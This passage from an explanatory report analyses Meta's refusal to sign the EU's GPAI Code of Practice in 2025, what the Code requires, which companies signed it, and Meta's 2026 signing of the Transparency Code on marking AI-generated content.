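Meta broke no promise by staying out, but its compliance work doesn't really explain the decision, since signing would have added so little to it. A more likely explanation is that Meta, which was campaigning publicly against European regulators, did not want to endorse one of their schemes. Meta never said so, but its later tone is consistent with that explanation. In December 2024 Clegg said that AI regulation in the EU was "stuck" and that Europe risked becoming a "museum continent", according to The Irish Times. He complained that legislators had written the AI Act before generative AI reached the public and then had to "retrofit" it,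 and that they were trying to "micromanage" a technology that was changing very fast.

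## The code Meta refused and the code it signed

The AI Pact left the rules on GPAI models to a separate code of practice. In September 2024 the Commission asked independent experts to write it. They produced three drafts before the final version, the GPAI Code, appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). Eight days later Meta refused to sign it. In July 2026 the company signed a different code, on marking AI-generated content.

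### What the GPAI Code requires

The GPAI Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a GPAI model, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the AI Act, unlike in the DSA, that term means a risk that comes specifically from the most capable models and could do widespread harm in the EU, for instance to public health or security.

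Companies that sign the transparency chapter document each model on a standard form. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) lists five measures in the copyright chapter. Signatories adopt a copyright policy, collect only lawfully accessible material from the web, and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their rights. They also reduce the risk that their models will produce infringing output, and appoint someone to receive complaints.

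The safety and security chapter is by far the longest. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure that a company follows before it releases a model:

- It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose and estimates how likely and how severe each one is.
- It decides whether those risks are acceptable, using criteria it has already written down and justified.
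- If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going any further.
- It sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release.

Companies write their own criteria, but the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to consider four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and humans losing control of the model.

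Signing doesn't change a company's legal duties. A provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text of the Act reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Signatories can use the GPAI Code to show compliance instead, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its opening pages.

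Companies that don't sign the code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry warned this would create a two-tier system that shielded signatories and exposed other companies to legal risk.

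### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan replaced Clegg as Meta's policy chief in early 2025. On 4 February, at a Meta event in Brussels, he said the draft code would bring in "even more rules that go beyond the AI Act" and that these were "frankly, unworkable". Meta would not sign it "as it stands today", according to Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*. Kaplan also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Eight digital industry lobby groups had told the Commission in January that the draft added requirements from outside the Act, according to Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*.

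His February remarks left room for Meta to sign a better draft, but on 18 July he ruled out signing the final one. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote on LinkedIn. He said the GPAI Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reports that he also said Meta shared European businesses' fears that "this over-reach will throttle the development and deployment" of the most advanced models in Europe. The press reports do not quote him naming a specific measure or uncertainty.

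The Commission's answer was mostly a warning. Régnier told Bloomberg that providers who did not sign would "have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. A spokesperson told Politico that the GPAI Code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. Neither reply addressed the charge of overreach. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the GPAI Code is "adequate" for demonstrating compliance, which means that following the Code is enough but doesn't show that the Act requires everything in it.

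### Does the GPAI Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan's complaint is strongest on outside testing. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It doesn't require the testers to come from outside the company. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", to be used "as appropriate", which suggests that a company may choose between them.

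The GPAI Code removes most of that choice. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. They can skip the independent testing only if the model is no riskier than one already found acceptable, or if they looked early for evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. When the first draft appeared, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for such external audits.

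After release, signatories must still give enough independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Article 55 contains nothing so specific. It obliges providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and a code of practice is meant to explain how. Outside testing is a reasonable method, since a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result.

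The AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for respecting rights holders' reservations. The GPAI Code also covers what a model produces. Signatories must install "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop a model from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, according to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain. Under an earlier draft, companies only had to make reasonable efforts to avoid copyright-infringing sites, but the final version required them to exclude those sites. Meta had lobbied hardest on copyright in 2023, so the issue may have weighed heavily in its refusal, though Kaplan did not say so.

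The effect on open models is mixed. Providers of open-source models do not have to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, and a company can give evaluators access simply by publishing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But safeguards must withstand further training meant to remove them, which is much harder to ensure once anyone can download and alter the model. A company may also have to withdraw or recall a model whose risks prove unacceptable, and it cannot recall copies that others have saved. Kaplan's February complaint about open-source hurdles therefore had some substance.

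Kaplan was right that the GPAI Code contains requirements the Act's articles do not spell out. But "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, at least for outside testing and copyright, where the Code elaborates duties the Act already imposes. A company that disliked the Code's method could also propose its own.

His point about legal uncertainty is a weaker reason not to sign, because the uncertainty comes from the Act and Meta faces it whether or not it signs. The experts who wrote the safety chapter did criticise the law's unclear scope. They had assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the Act's threshold for systemic risk might soon catch hundreds of models.

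### The companies that signed

By 9 September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole GPAI Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta was not on the Commission's list, and neither were Apple or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Several of the signatories had shared Meta's doubts. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that Google publicly criticised the draft in the same month as Kaplan. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission refused. Mistral had still signed the code by the time Kaplan cited European businesses' fears. It also publishes open models, so the GPAI Code can't be impossible for every company that does, though Meta's larger models may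 face more of its safety requirements.

A week before Meta refused, OpenAI announced that it would sign. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the company would probably sign too but said, "We need to read the documents," according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Anthropic and Google had not yet stated their positions.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Instead of rejecting the whole code, Meta could have done the same if its main objection was to the copyright rules, or signed only the other two chapters if it objected to outside testing.

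### What changed in the AI Act after June 2023

The GPAI Code implements a part of the AI Act that was not yet final when Zuckerberg met Breton. Parliament's draft applied its risk-assessment duties to all foundation models. The final Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and divides them into two groups.

All providers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

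The final version is narrower than Parliament's draft in one important respect, because it requires systemic risk assessments only for the most capable models. It judges a model largely by its capabilities, before anyone knows what people will use it for, whereas many companies in 2023 had wanted the law to look at uses. The approach could still be called risk-based, since riskier models carry heavier duties.

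Meta's refusal doesn't clearly contradict the agreement that Breton reported. Zuckerberg could not have endorsed a two-tier system that was not yet in the draft, or a code that came out two years later. Kaplan's formal complaint was that the GPAI Code went beyond the Act, which is compatible with accepting the Act. His remark about Europe's "wrong path" is harder to reconcile with the word "aligned", but it is a general criticism and doesn't reject the risk-based approach.

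### The code Meta signed

Watermarking was the only specific AI measure that Breton said he and Zuckerberg agreed on. Article 50 of the final AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a way that software can detect. The Commission published the Transparency Code on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply, and the duties applied from 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

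Under the Transparency Code, providers mark content in two layers. They attach digitally signed metadata, which records the file's origin and shows whether anyone has tampered with it, and they embed an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Metadata can carry more information but is easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is more likely to survive, though determined users can sometimes remove it. Providers also offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their systems.

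These rules make up the first of the code's two sections. The second is for "deployers", organisations that use AI systems to produce content. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Meta signed only the first section, for providers, according to the list that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. This was normal for a large AI developer; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI did the same.

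| Company | AI Pact pledges | GPAI Code | Transparency Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | No | Providers' section |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Providers' section |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Providers' section |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Providers' section |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Providers' section |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Providers' section |

Meta's announcement was much friendlier than Kaplan's statement a year earlier. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, wrote that signing reflected the company's commitment to helping people identify AI-generated media. He said Meta had announced its approach to labelling such content in February 2024 and had recently launched a research demonstration of a tool that detects images made with its own AI. But he warned against a "growing array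 of different labels and disclosures" that would overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity for providers.

This concern is reasonable, since people may stop noticing labels they see everywhere, but it applies mainly to visible labels. The marks Meta agreed to add are for software to read and need not appear on screen.

The Transparency Code probably appealed to Meta because it was close to what the company already did and had no requirements on training data or outside safety tests. Not signing was also less attractive than it was for the GPAI Code, which the Commission enforces centrally. According to the European Commission, companies that comply with the marking rules in their own way must satisfy different national authorities, each of which assesses their methods individually.

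Meta's signature is the closest match between what Breton reported about AI in 2023 and what the company later did. But it is only modest evidence of a voluntary commitment, because Meta signed weeks before the marking duty was due to take effect, and the duty would have applied whether or not it signed.

### Enforcement and the Muse models

The rules on GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

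Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This gives Meta more time for its older Llama models but not for Muse, the family it launched in April 2026. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Meta did not say whether it would publish the model's weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

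Publishing the weights would probably not save Meta much regulatory work. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the Act excuses genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it almost certainly counts as a systemic-risk model. Meta would then have to evaluate it and reduce its risks whether or not it released the weights.

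Meta has not publicly explained how its Muse models meet these duties. The European Commission says companies that have not signed the GPAI Code can tell it confidentially how they intend to comply. Meta may have done so without the public knowing.
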